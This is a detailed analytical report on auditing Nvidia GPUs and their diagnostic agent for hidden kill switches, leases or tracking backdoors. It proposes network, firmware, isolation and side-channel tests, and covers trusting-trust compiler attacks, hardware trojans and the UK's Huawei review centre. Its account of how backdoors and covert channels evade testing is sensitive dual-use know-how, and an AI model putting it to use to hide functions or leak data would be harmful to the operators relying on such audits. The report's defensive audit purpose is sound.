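The security company Eclypsium found such a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software from the American company AMI. While studying AMI's fix for a similar problem from 2023, its researchers discovered that an attacker could still bypass the login remotely. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* dates the disclosure to March 2025. AMI issued patches that month, but by then Eclypsium had identified more than 1,000 servers whose MegaRAC controllers were exposed to the internet, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*.

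On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives federal agencies until 16 July to apply the fix or another protection, or else stop using the product. The listing does not identify the attackers or their victims.

Unlike Yutong and Newag, AMI had no reason to dispute the finding, because Eclypsium accused it of a mistake rather than a secret plan. Researchers could demonstrate the mistake without knowing anyone's motives.

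GPU servers have the same kind of controller, a baseboard management controller (BMC), so a criminal could take them over through an unpatched BMC even if no foreign government has a secret kill switch. Public evidence shows that attackers have used a BMC flaw, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used a kill switch in an Nvidia GPU.

### Which methods would work on a GPU?

Before the bus test, Indstøy, Tjomsland and colleagues had spent two and a half years collecting data from a Chinese electric car, a NIO ES8. They found that it sent and received data even when it appeared to be off, and that 90% of the data packets went to China. They could not read most of the traffic, because 70% of the packets were heavily encrypted and used an unknown protocol. The car is the clearest example of inspection by observing network traffic, a method that played little part in the published evidence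 from the other cases.

| Method | Where investigators used it | What it revealed | How well it suits a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | EY's review of buses | The manufacturer's stated update procedures | Easy, but depends on the maker's honesty |
| Recording network traffic | NIO car | Where data went, but mostly not its contents | Easier than on a car |
| Reading firmware | Newag trains, AMI's controllers | The conditions for a lock, and a flaw in the login | Harder, because the code is large and partly encrypted |
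| Opening the hardware | Yutong bus, solar equipment | A SIM card module in the bus; undocumented devices in the solar equipment, according to unnamed sources | Good for circuit boards, poor for circuits inside the chip |

#### Network traffic

A GPU's network traffic is easier to monitor than a vehicle's because it normally passes through the operator's server. A bus with its own SIM card can exchange data with its manufacturer without using the operator's network.

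The contents of the messages are also easier to obtain, at least for Nvidia's diagnostic service, because the operator can compile a version of the open-source agent that saves each message before encrypting it. The NIO team had no such access to the car's software.

Ruter is trying to gain similar control over its buses by delaying incoming updates so it can examine them first. A GPU operator can already hold back a driver or firmware file, but finding a hidden function may be nearly impossible if Nvidia has encrypted the part of the file that contains it.

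Recordings of network traffic would not have revealed the idle timer in the Polish trains, and they would not reveal a similar timer in a GPU either.

#### Firmware

Dragon Sector's method was the only one in these cases that revealed what conditions would trigger a shutdown. Repeating it on a GPU would be much harder because the firmware files are large and unlabelled, and some are encrypted.

The signature check on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs would also stop a researcher from changing one suspicious instruction and running the altered version to see what happens.

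Nvidia has a legitimate reason to encrypt some of its firmware. Eclypsium noted that AMI's unencrypted files made it relatively simple to develop an attack. But unencrypted files also help researchers find flaws, so encryption protects customers from some intruders while making it harder to check on the maker.

Researchers would also have to consider the legal risk. Newag sued over copyright, even though it accepted that Dragon Sector had not changed the trains' software. A laboratory that wanted to publish extracts from Nvidia's firmware would be wise to get legal advice, or a contract permitting the work, before starting.

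#### Hardware

Taking a GPU server apart is a sensible way to look for an undocumented radio. A radio needs an antenna, and a server's metal case would weaken its signal, so a radio that worked reliably in a data centre would be difficult to hide. An inspector could compare the parts on a GPU board with the manufacturer's list, or with another board of the same model.

That comparison would reveal little about the chip itself. A small circuit that stops the chip under certain conditions would be harder to spot than an extra radio, because the chip has billions of transistors. The circuit would not need an antenna if a timer or a sensor on the chip triggered it.

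#### Having a broken machine to examine

The Polish researchers had another advantage that GPU inspectors may never have. The locks had already stopped several trains, so the researchers knew there was something to find and could compare locked trains with working ones. The locks also affected parked trains by mistake, which gave the railway another reason to be suspicious.

A kill switch meant for a war or a trade dispute might remain unused for a GPU's whole life, so inspectors would have no failed chip to compare with working ones. If GPUs did start to fail in a strange pattern, the operator should keep some of them unchanged, because resetting them or installing new firmware could erase the best evidence.

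## Which tests would an outside auditor need to run?

An auditor who has no failed GPU to examine has to try to cause a failure. Twelve tests would cover the diagnostic service and the chip reasonably well. Five are for the service, here Fleet Intelligence, and seven are for the GPU and its server. An operator can run eleven of them without Nvidia's help, though some need expensive equipment or partners abroad.

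Before starting, the auditor should pick GPUs at random from ordinary stock, because a maker that knew which units would be tested could supply clean ones. The auditor should also turn off automatic updates, record every firmware version and setting, and write down in advance which results would count as a failure.

### Testing the service

| Test | Claim tested | Access and equipment | Result that would refute the claim |
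|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic recording | A server that is not enrolled sends Nvidia nothing | Access to the server's cables, a network tap for each one, a recording computer | Unexplained contact with Nvidia or an unknown address before enrolment or after unenrolment |
| Field comparison | The agent sends only what Nvidia lists | Administrator rights, a decrypting proxy | A field that is missing from the list |
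| Rounding filter | Fault detection works without the finest digits | The same proxy, a Fleet Intelligence account | Nvidia's service rejects rounded readings or misses faults that it caught before |
| Substitute server | No reply from the service can change the machine | Administrator rights, a second server | A file, program or setting changes because of a reply |
| Rebuild | The shipped agent comes from the published code | The source code and Nvidia's build tools | A difference that version labels and compilers do not explain |

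#### Traffic recording

A tap copies everything that passes through a cable. It has to sit outside the server, because the agent runs with administrator rights and could hide its traffic from a recorder on the same machine. The management controller and any BlueField card need taps too.

The auditor records network traffic for a week in each of four states: agent absent, installed but not enrolled, enrolled, and unenrolled. The first week gives a baseline of ordinary traffic, such as time checks. In the second, the auditor needs to check whether the agent sends a usage signal before anyone enrolls it. Nvidia built the agent on a program called GPUd, which, according to Lepton AI, sends a small anonymous usage signal by default even if nobody registers it.

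GPUd also has code that measures network delays to relay servers run by the networking company Tailscale. Delays to servers in several known places can help locate a machine. NVIDIA doesn't list such a component in its own agent, so any traffic from the agent to those relays would need an explanation.

In the enrolled week, the agent's default schedule is 1,440 health exports, 24 inventories and one attestation check a day. The number of connections will not match these totals exactly, because the agent retries failed messages and has separate addresses for metrics and logs, as pkg.go.dev's *config* (2026) documents. A regular message outside the schedule would still stand out. One attestation check a day is a small sample, but the operator can shorten the interval to five minutes to get 288 checks a day.

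A clean recording shows that nothing unexpected left through those cables in those four weeks. It does not show what the encrypted messages contained.

#### Field comparison

The operator routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, using a setting that Nvidia provides, and configures the server to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy decrypts each message, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it on. A firewall blocks all other outbound connections. If the agent rejects the proxy's certificate, the operator can use a modified agent that saves its own messages.

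The auditor then checks every field against NVIDIA's published list. It also helps to give a server, a disk and a running program distinctive invented names, then search the decrypted messages for them. The server name should appear, because server names are on the list, but the name of a customer's program should not.

The published code suggests that the agent may send two items missing from Nvidia's list of machine metadata. pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026) has a field for the version of DCGM, the program that reads the GPUs, and pkg.go.dev's *collector* (2026) gives each record a place for the agent's own settings. The DCGM version is harmless, but the settings could show Nvidia which readings an operator has turned off. An auditor could confirm whether the agent sends these items by decrypting its traffic.

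If every field matches, a permitted number could still carry a hidden message in its last digits.

#### Rounding filter

The same proxy can round readings before passing them on. The auditor sends exact readings from some servers and rounded ones from others, then causes the same mild fault on both, for instance by restricting the cooling until the GPUs slow down. If Nvidia's dashboard raises the same alert for both groups, the operator can keep rounding the readings permanently and lose little diagnostic value.

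A failure here would be weak evidence of spying, since Nvidia might have a good reason to reject altered data.

The filter cannot alter attestation data, because changing even one bit would invalidate the signature. Common elliptic-curve signatures depend on a random number that the signer chooses, and hostile firmware could choose it to encode a hidden message. One signature a day could carry the GPU's location. To prevent this, the operator would have to turn attestation off.

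#### Substitute server

This test checks whether the agent is "read-only". According to NVIDIA, the enrolment command accepts any HTTPS address, so the auditor can enrol the agent with their own server. The agent exports its readings in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data that free software can receive. The auditor has to write the server's enrolment code, but can copy the message format from the agent's source code.

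1. Record a hash of every file on the GPU server, the running programs, the GPU's clock and power limits, and its firmware versions.
2. Enrol the agent with the substitute server, which gives it an invented credential and its own addresses.
3. Send ordinary replies for a day. Any changes in this period, such as new entries in the agent's database, become the baseline.
4. Send the replies a hostile server might try: redirections to other addresses, malformed or oversized data, and requests in GPUd's format that name a software version to install or new configuration values.
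5. Repeat the first step and compare.

The agent should ignore the GPUd requests. pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026) describes a simplified program without "package management, control plane connectivity, fault injection, and plugin systems". But the same page defines an address for injecting faults, and the agent still has its local option for injecting them. The description is probably out of date, but the discrepancy is a good reason to test the program as well as read about it.

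If the auditor's test commands change nothing, the agent might still obey commands that carry Nvidia's signature, which the auditor cannot forge. The source code would show whether the agent checks for that signature.

The random number used in attestation also reaches the GPU itself from the real service. In principle, firmware could shut the GPU down when it receives one particular number. A 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so no tester would find the right one by chance.

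#### Rebuild

NVIDIA's *Development* explains how to build the agent with version 1.26.4 of the Go programming language and the packaging tool GoReleaser. The command `make package-snapshot` produces installable packages meant for testing, which will probably have a different version label from the official release. For a fair comparison, the auditor should build the exact tagged version that the operator installed.

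If the two programs have the same hash, they are the same. If not, the auditor unpacks both and compares them file by file. The agent includes some C code, so a different C compiler could produce a mismatch even if the source code is the same. Running `go version -m /usr/bin/fleetint` prints the Go version and the libraries recorded in the shipped program, which helps narrow down the cause.

A match says nothing about the driver, NVML or DCGM, and a perfectly honest agent would pass on false readings from any of them.

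### Testing the device

| Test | Claim tested | Access and equipment | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The GPU works without outside contact | A room with power and cooling but no outside network | Isolated GPUs stop or slow down while connected ones carry on |
| Clock | The GPU has no expiry date | Administrator rights on the server and its management controller | The GPU stops or slows after a change of date |
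| Apparent location | The GPU behaves the same wherever it seems to be | Relays in several countries, or a substitute server that adds delay | Speed, settings or updates change with the location |
| Control unit | Any fault is ordinary wear or chance | Matching GPUs with the same work and cooling | Only the GPUs under test develop the fault |
| Controller and bus | Nothing reaches or leaves the GPU by a side route | Physical access, a bus analyser, a probe for the management link | An exchange that the operator's software did not start |
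| Firmware comparison | Every customer gets the same firmware | Cooperating operators in several countries | Different measurements for the same version and settings |
| Source review | No outside signal or hidden counter can disable the GPU | Nvidia's agreement, a secure room, firmware specialists | Code that connects such a signal or counter to a shutdown |

#### Isolation and clock

The auditor should state the length of the isolation in advance, since a clean result can only rule out leases shorter than that. The isolated servers can share a closed network with a recorder on it, which would capture any request for a renewal. The test has to exclude products with disclosed licences, such as Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, because those licences may lapse for ordinary reasons.

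Moving the clock forward saves time, but it works only on a mechanism that relies on the date. The auditor has to change the server's clock, the management controller's clock and any local time server together. Some failures will be innocent, because programs can stop working when the security certificates they depend on expire. If a GPU stops, the auditor sets the date back. If the GPU then recovers, it was almost certainly checking the date. If it doesn't recover, it may still have been checking, because a careful designer could make the chip remember the latest date it had seen.

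Changing the date won't speed up a counter inside the chip. An auditor can shorten the wait a little by keeping the GPU busy at its highest clock speed. A lease of 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 30 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second and 22.6 days at 2 billion.

Passing both tests does not rule out a trigger that activates only after a longer wait, or one that does not depend on time or contact.

#### Apparent location

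The Polish trains locked themselves at competitors' workshops, so it is realistic to look for a shutdown that depends on location. The auditor routes the server's traffic through relays in different countries and changes the server's time zone and compute zone to match. For each location, the auditor measures the GPU's speed and notes which updates it receives. Running this test against Nvidia's live service could look like smuggling, so it would be wise to warn the company first or use the substitute server.

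Added delay can make a GPU seem farther from a landmark, but not nearer. If the chip checked its location by timing its own signed exchanges with a landmark in Beijing, an auditor in Frankfurt would have to take it to Beijing to test how it behaves there.

#### Control unit

Every result above needs a control group, because GPUs also fail without tampering. The control GPUs should be the same model with the same firmware, preferably from the same production batch. Both groups run an identical job each day, and the auditor compares run time, power use and logged fault codes. Temperature differences would hide a secret 3% slowdown in a single measurement, but ninety daily measurements make it much easier to see.

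This comparison has a blind spot, since it cannot reveal a fault that develops in both groups alike.

#### Controller and bus

The tap on the management port already shows whether anybody contacts the management controller from outside. The auditor also connects a probe to the slow control link between the controller and the GPU to see what the controller sends, and fits a bus analyser between the card and its slot to see what the GPU does to the rest of the server.

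A modern data-centre GPU can exchange about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction over its PCIe slot, so recording one direction for an hour would take about 230 terabytes of storage. The auditor therefore has to limit the recording to unusual events, such as a GPU accessing a network card when no job requires it. The IOMMU, which restricts the GPU's access to the server's memory, can also log the requests it blocks.

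The analyser cannot show what happens inside the chip or on the separate NVLink connections between GPUs. It will also miss anything its filter treats as normal.

#### Firmware comparison and source review

Operators in several countries install the same driver and firmware, then compare their chips' signed measurements and stored settings. The auditor repeats the measurement after each of the other tests, which would reveal whether something replaced the firmware during testing. Matching results across operators would not rule out a kill switch or tracking backdoor that every customer received.

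Only source review lets auditors look directly for a trigger, including one that would never fire during a trial. Reviewers would need the firmware that Nvidia encrypts, the boot ROM and the build tools, probably on Nvidia's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. They should start from the code that can stop or slow the chip and work backwards through everything that can activate it, paying attention to counters, dates, stored settings and the attestation number. They should then compile the code themselves and compare the result with the firmware on the operator's GPUs, to check that they reviewed the same program.

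A clean review would cover one release. It would not cover the circuits or the next update, and reviewers can miss well-disguised code.

### An example with 20 GPUs

Suppose an operator has ten servers, each with two plug-in GPUs. Five servers stay connected with correct clocks. The other five go into a room without outside connections for 90 days, and the auditor moves their clocks forward by 365 days at the start. All 20 GPUs run the same jobs day and night. Assume any lease was last renewed just before the isolation began.

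| Hidden lease | What happens to the isolated GPUs |
|---|---|
| 30 days of running time | They stop on day 31 |
| 3.9 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles | They stop on day 23, at 2 billion cycles a second |
| Expires after six months by the server's date | They stop on day 1, at the next check |
| Expires after 400 days by the server's date | They stop on day 36 |
| 180 days of running time | Missed |
| Expires after two years by the server's date | Missed, because the clocks reach only day 455 |
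| 30 days, but a new driver package renews it | Missed if staff install the package during the test |
| 30 days, but it applies only in clusters of over 1,000 GPUs | Missed |

The experiment therefore detects simple leases of up to 90 days of running time or 455 calendar days. If servers stopped on day 36, the cause could be either a 35-day lease on running time or a 400-day lease based on the date. Correcting the clock on one of the stopped servers would usually show which it was.

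If a lease is present in every chip, all ten isolated GPUs should stop and the ten controls should not. With ten failures among 20 GPUs, chance alone would put them all in the isolated group once in 184,756 trials. Fewer failures are harder to interpret. For *k* failures, the probability that all of them fall in the isolated half is

C(10, *k*) / C(20, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. That gives 50% for one failure, 24% for two, 11% for three and 4% for four. Even four would be less convincing if they came from two servers, since one bad power supply can take out both GPUs in a machine.

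The sample is also too small to find a function that only a few chips contain. If 5% of a large shipment had it, ten randomly chosen GPUs would include an affected chip only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). About 26% of the shipment would have to be affected for that chance to reach 95%.

### Measuring a GPU without trusting its own readings

The speed and power comparisons above depend on accurate measurements. If the auditor reads power and clock speed through Nvidia's software, hostile firmware could supply false values. Even without tampering, the readings may be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on A100-generation chips.

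Several research groups have been working on independent measurements, mostly to catch operators who secretly train AI models in breach of an agreement. An auditor looking for backdoors would be investigating the GPU's maker instead, but could use the same instruments.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of an H200 GPU with a Rogowski probe, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. They took 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a finished model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. That accuracy is good for such short samples, but a day contains 17,280 of them, so a 3% error rate would produce about 520 wrong answers a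 day unless the monitor combined many samples before deciding.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work. It learned what permitted work looked like from 23.4 hours of recordings, which also covered training, and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator ran training while the permitted work was being recorded, the detector could later miss hidden training. This problem is worse for an auditor looking for a backdoor, because a hidden function that was active from the first day would become part of the normal pattern.

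*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a whole building's power use. In simulations with a meter taking at least two readings a second, it found 96% or more of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, concealing it in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of runs. Power data from real buildings may be messier than the simulated data.

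An external power meter would be good at detecting that a GPU had slowed down, or was working hard when it should have been idle. It would be nearly useless for detecting firmware that sends a short hidden message, because sending one takes almost no energy.

#### Timing the GPU with puzzles

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, took another approach. They gave GPUs problems whose answers another computer can check, and timed the replies. This needs no trusted firmware or counters from the maker. They tried four kinds of problem on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100:

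- Hash puzzles, in which the GPU tries inputs until one produces a hash below a target.
- Chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra processors cannot shorten the chain.
- Multiplication of very large matrices, with 32,768 rows and columns, which exercises the tensor cores used for AI.
- A memory test, in which the GPU stores a large block of random data and has to compute a hash from it when a challenge arrives at an unpredictable moment.

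The first three took longer when the GPU was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays. A GPU secretly running below its normal speed should cause similar delays. Detecting a slowdown with hash puzzles takes many runs because solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of *n* puzzles then has a relative error of about 1/√*n*, so an auditor would need about 400 puzzles for a 10% slowdown to equal two standard errors. The step-by-step chains had much more consistent times.

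The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block of data, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's memory than when it was in the GPU's. Across 550 measurements, the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. The test hardly slowed the model running alongside it, but the block fills three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. The other methods used less memory, but they ran continuously, which raised power use and visibly slowed the model.

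Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often these methods give false alarms or miss real activity, and they left formal thresholds for each type of chip to later work. An auditor would have to establish these error rates and thresholds with control units before relying on the methods.

A hidden limiter could also slow large training jobs without slowing the puzzles. Nvidia's mining limiter similarly detected and slowed one kind of calculation, but not games. The auditor should therefore time the customer's real work too.

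### How rival states might inspect each other's hardware

Governments that wanted to check each other's use of AI chips would have to solve much of the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes ways to do this checking. Some of them involve putting monitoring devices in the inspected country's data centres. Like a GPU customer, that country would worry that equipment designed by a rival might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

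Their answer is to keep the devices simple. Both sides would vet one open design and use it everywhere. The inspected country would oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. It would limit what the devices could send, often by keeping them off the internet, which would also make it harder for the rival to send a sabotage command to many devices at once.

Little of this applies to a GPU, which is neither simple nor open. Random tear-downs would still help to find modified chips hidden in a large order. If 1% of 10,000 GPUs had an extra circuit, inspectors who took apart 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one, provided that they could recognise the circuit. This would destroy $9 million worth of chips at $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate.

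Recognising the circuit is the harder part. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an unsolved research problem, and the maker would have to hand over the files. Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with better-secured chips would cost about $120 billion.

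Baker and colleagues' proposals include a disclosed lease that slows the chips unless the inspecting state regularly confirms that they are following the rules. They recognise that a rival could abuse this power, and describe a milder arrangement in which the inspected country's own chips would grant the licences, and the inspecting state could see every licence but not refuse one.

### Which tests answer which questions?

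Of the four questions about what a channel can do, the twelve tests are least useful for determining who can alter the mechanism later, because that depends largely on the signing keys, which Nvidia holds outside the machine.

| Test | What can leave? | What can enter and change behaviour? | Who can alter it later? | Can the operator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic recording | Destinations, times and amounts | Contact from outside | | Whether unenrolling stops the messages |
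| Field comparison | Contents | Contents of replies | | |
| Rounding filter | Whether the operator can remove detail | | | Whether the service works with less data |
| Substitute server | | Whether replies change the machine | Whether a reply can install new software | |
| Rebuild | What the agent's code can send | Which replies the code acts on | Whether the agent can update itself | |
| Isolation | Requests for renewal | | | Whether the GPU needs outside contact |
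| Clock | | | | Whether the GPU has an expiry date |
| Apparent location | Whether messages change with location | Whether updates or settings change with location | | |
| Control unit | | | | Whether cutting contact costs performance |
| Controller and bus | Side routes out | Side routes in | Whether the controller delivers new firmware | |
| Firmware comparison | | Whether something has replaced the firmware | Whether customers receive different versions | |
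| Source review | What the firmware can send | Every trigger that reviewers can find | Which keys the chip accepts | Hidden leases in the firmware |

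## What can no test rule out, and what can stand in for proof?

An auditor could run all twelve tests on an Nvidia GPU, find nothing, and still miss a kill switch. A repeatable experiment in which one chip shuts down on an outside signal proves that a kill switch exists, but a clean result covers only the signals the auditor sent, the time the auditor waited and the code the reviewers read. An honest maker therefore cannot prove by testing alone that its chips have no kill switch.

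### A trigger that nobody could guess

Imagine firmware that holds a secret 64-bit number and shuts the GPU down when that number arrives in a message. A 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. An auditor who could try a billion of them every second would need

2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

to try them all, and about 292 years on average to hit the right one. A 90-day test would cover 0.04% of the values.

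In theory, a thousand GPUs, each making a billion guesses a second, could try every 64-bit value in seven months. But a designer can easily use a longer number, and at 128 bits the same GPUs would need about 10¹⁹ years. A billion guesses a second is also a very optimistic rate. At ten attestation requests a second, one GPU would need 58 billion years to try every 64-bit value.

Reading can reveal a trigger that guessing never would, because the code that checks for it has to exist somewhere in the chip.

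### Why clean runs do not add up

Engineers often use clean runs to put a limit on a failure rate. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

so 3,000 clean runs give 95% confidence that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 runs. This works for a loose connector, which is as likely to fail in the laboratory as anywhere else.

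The formula holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of the runs that matter. Someone who builds a kill switch chooses when it acts, and can make it stay inactive in every test and act on the first day of a war. Clean runs would then give no information about that day, whether there were 3,000 or 3 million. More tests help only if they create new conditions, and then only against triggers that depend on those conditions.

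### What source review can miss

A chip does not run source code. A program called a compiler first translates the source into instructions for the processor, and Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in no source code at all. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system. His method had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognised Unix's login program and made it accept an extra password of his choosing.
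2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler recognised its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the result and deleted both changes from the source.

From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean. But each new compiler still inherited the two changes from the old one, and each new login program still accepted Thompson's password. He warned that such bugs are harder to find in lower-level programs, and that a well-installed bug in a processor's microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

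Thompson had actually built this attack. People using the compiler noticed that it grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because of a bug in his code, but he is not sure whether they ever worked out the cause. A simpler attack spread much further in 2015, when attackers persuaded app developers to use a tampered copy of Apple's development tools. One security company estimated that the tampered copy put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps.

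Thompson's result matters for any review on Nvidia's premises. If the reviewers compiled the firmware with a compiler that Nvidia supplied, their copy could match the firmware on customers' GPUs exactly and still contain a function that isn't in the source code.

#### Checking one compiler with another

A practical answer took more than 20 years. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his 2009 dissertation, describes a check that uses a second, independent compiler. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, it works like this:

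1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, but it should behave in the same way, because both come from the same source.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden change, the two files are identical. If it has one like Thompson's, they differ, unless the second compiler has a matching change. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler containing a deliberate Trojan horse. The second compiler can be slow or flawed in other ways, so a suspicious reviewer could write one for the purpose.

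Others have since used the method on GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can rebuild a whole operating system. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and later with a different compiler, and got identical files every time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the systems share so many parts.

A match means that the source code accurately describes the program, but somebody still has to read that code. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which was found to add poorly documented telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. His method would not normally catch those calls.

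An outsider could apply the method to the tools used to build the Fleet Intelligence agent, since the agent's code and the Go compiler are open source. For the GPU's closed firmware, Nvidia would have to provide the source code for the firmware and its compiler, and a build process that gives the same result each time.

### Malicious changes to transistors

Firmware without a backdoor can also run on a sabotaged chip. Nvidia designs its GPUs but other companies manufacture them, so somebody at a factory could add a backdoor without Nvidia's knowledge. Nvidia's denial that its chips have backdoors could therefore be sincere but wrong.

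Two research projects that Wheeler cites show how small such a change can be. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker and colleagues changed the doping of existing transistors, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. They added no wires or transistors, so an inspector comparing the chip's visible layout with the design would see nothing extra.

In the second project, A2, University of Michigan researchers built a processor in 2016 with a malicious analogue circuit that can be as small as one logic gate. The circuit collects a little charge each time a certain rare event happens, and acts once enough has built up. In normal use the charge leaks away first, so ordinary tests miss it. A single employee at a chip factory could plant the circuit. A simple gate has about four transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so an inspector would be looking for one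 part in 20 billion.

The two projects show that the attack is possible and that testing normal functions is a poor way to find it, though neither project sabotaged a GPU.

Detection has improved more slowly. In 2019, Swiss and American researchers reported an X-ray method that can image a chip's interior without destroying it and might eventually let designers check finished chips against their plans. But an image of the wiring would probably not reveal a change in doping.

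Legal restrictions may also leave even a chip's designer without a complete plan to compare with the chip. Designers license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and according to Wheeler, those companies typically forbid them to obtain or use details of what is inside the blocks.

### How an audit goes out of date

An audit covers the firmware that was on the GPU at the time. Nvidia can sign a different version the next day, and an operator who installs it is relying on Nvidia again.

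The maker may not be free to warn its customers. In a passage Wheeler quotes, the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, point out that a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, because somebody could have coerced a developer "via some kind of a warrant or blackmail". American law already allows secrecy orders to accompany some demands for customer data.

It is less clear whether a US court could make Nvidia write and sign a harmful update. In 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could settle the question. That order was public, but outsiders might never learn of a secret one. Nvidia's August 2025 denial offers no protection against a later order. Buyers of Chinese AI chips have the same problem with Chinese law.

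### Six partial substitutes

Customers who cannot have proof can still make particular abuses harder, more visible or less damaging.

| Safeguard | Threat it reduces | GPU makers that take part | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing source-review centre | Hidden functions and flaws in the versions that reviewers read | None publicly known | Circuits, and versions nobody has read |
| Independent firmware review | Flaws that an intruder could use | AMD and Intel were early participants | Anything the maker does not submit or publish |
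| Open root of trust | Hidden functions in the first start-up code | Nvidia and AMD co-founded Caliptra | The rest of the chip's firmware |
| Public release log | A secret version for one customer | None publicly known | Functions in the version that everyone receives |
| Customer approval of updates | A hostile update at a moment the maker chooses | Operators can do most of it alone | Functions already on the chip |
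| Isolation | Outside commands and leaks of data | Operators can do it alone | Timers, leases and triggers hidden in data |

#### The British centre for Huawei

The best-documented review centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The British government wanted to manage the risk of using telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and Huawei agreed to let security-cleared specialists in Britain examine its products and source code. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes a centre owned by a Huawei subsidiary but staffed by 39 people who needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre chaired its oversight board, and an accounting firm checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

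For years, the reviewers could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the source code. When it delivered everything again in 2017, all the new packages contained more code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report. Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same product twice. After much work on four pilot products, they and the reviewers could repeat the build for one.

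A year later, no British operator had been able to install that one version, because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed outdated tools, some of which gave different results from the same input, and poor records of which components went into which version.

By the end of 2019, the centre had matched source code to the finished product for eight builds. HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) still called this work "a bespoke project" that might not last. Reviewers also had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators, and large patches kept changing the products. Huawei then promised matching builds for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

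The centre found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone. The National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on bad engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Operators learned what to fix, but the findings do not clear Huawei of having hidden anything. The board also warned that a match between source code and product does not assure security.

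The centre also depended on politics. American sanctions led Huawei to replace components, which made its products harder to assess. In 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had not published any of the annual reports since 2021, although the work in Banbury continued.

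Nvidia might do better technically if its builds are tidier, but it would have a good reason to refuse such a centre in China, because reviewers learn about flaws before they are fixed. In 2019, Huawei had to wait for the full details of one serious flaw while Britain protected its own networks. A Chinese centre could likewise withhold details of flaws in GPUs that American companies and agencies also use.

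#### Independent firmware reviews

In October 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, launched a less political option called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A maker picks an approved security company to examine the firmware and write a short report that any customer can read. The programme is meant to cover updates too, because one-off reviews miss problems that later updates introduce.

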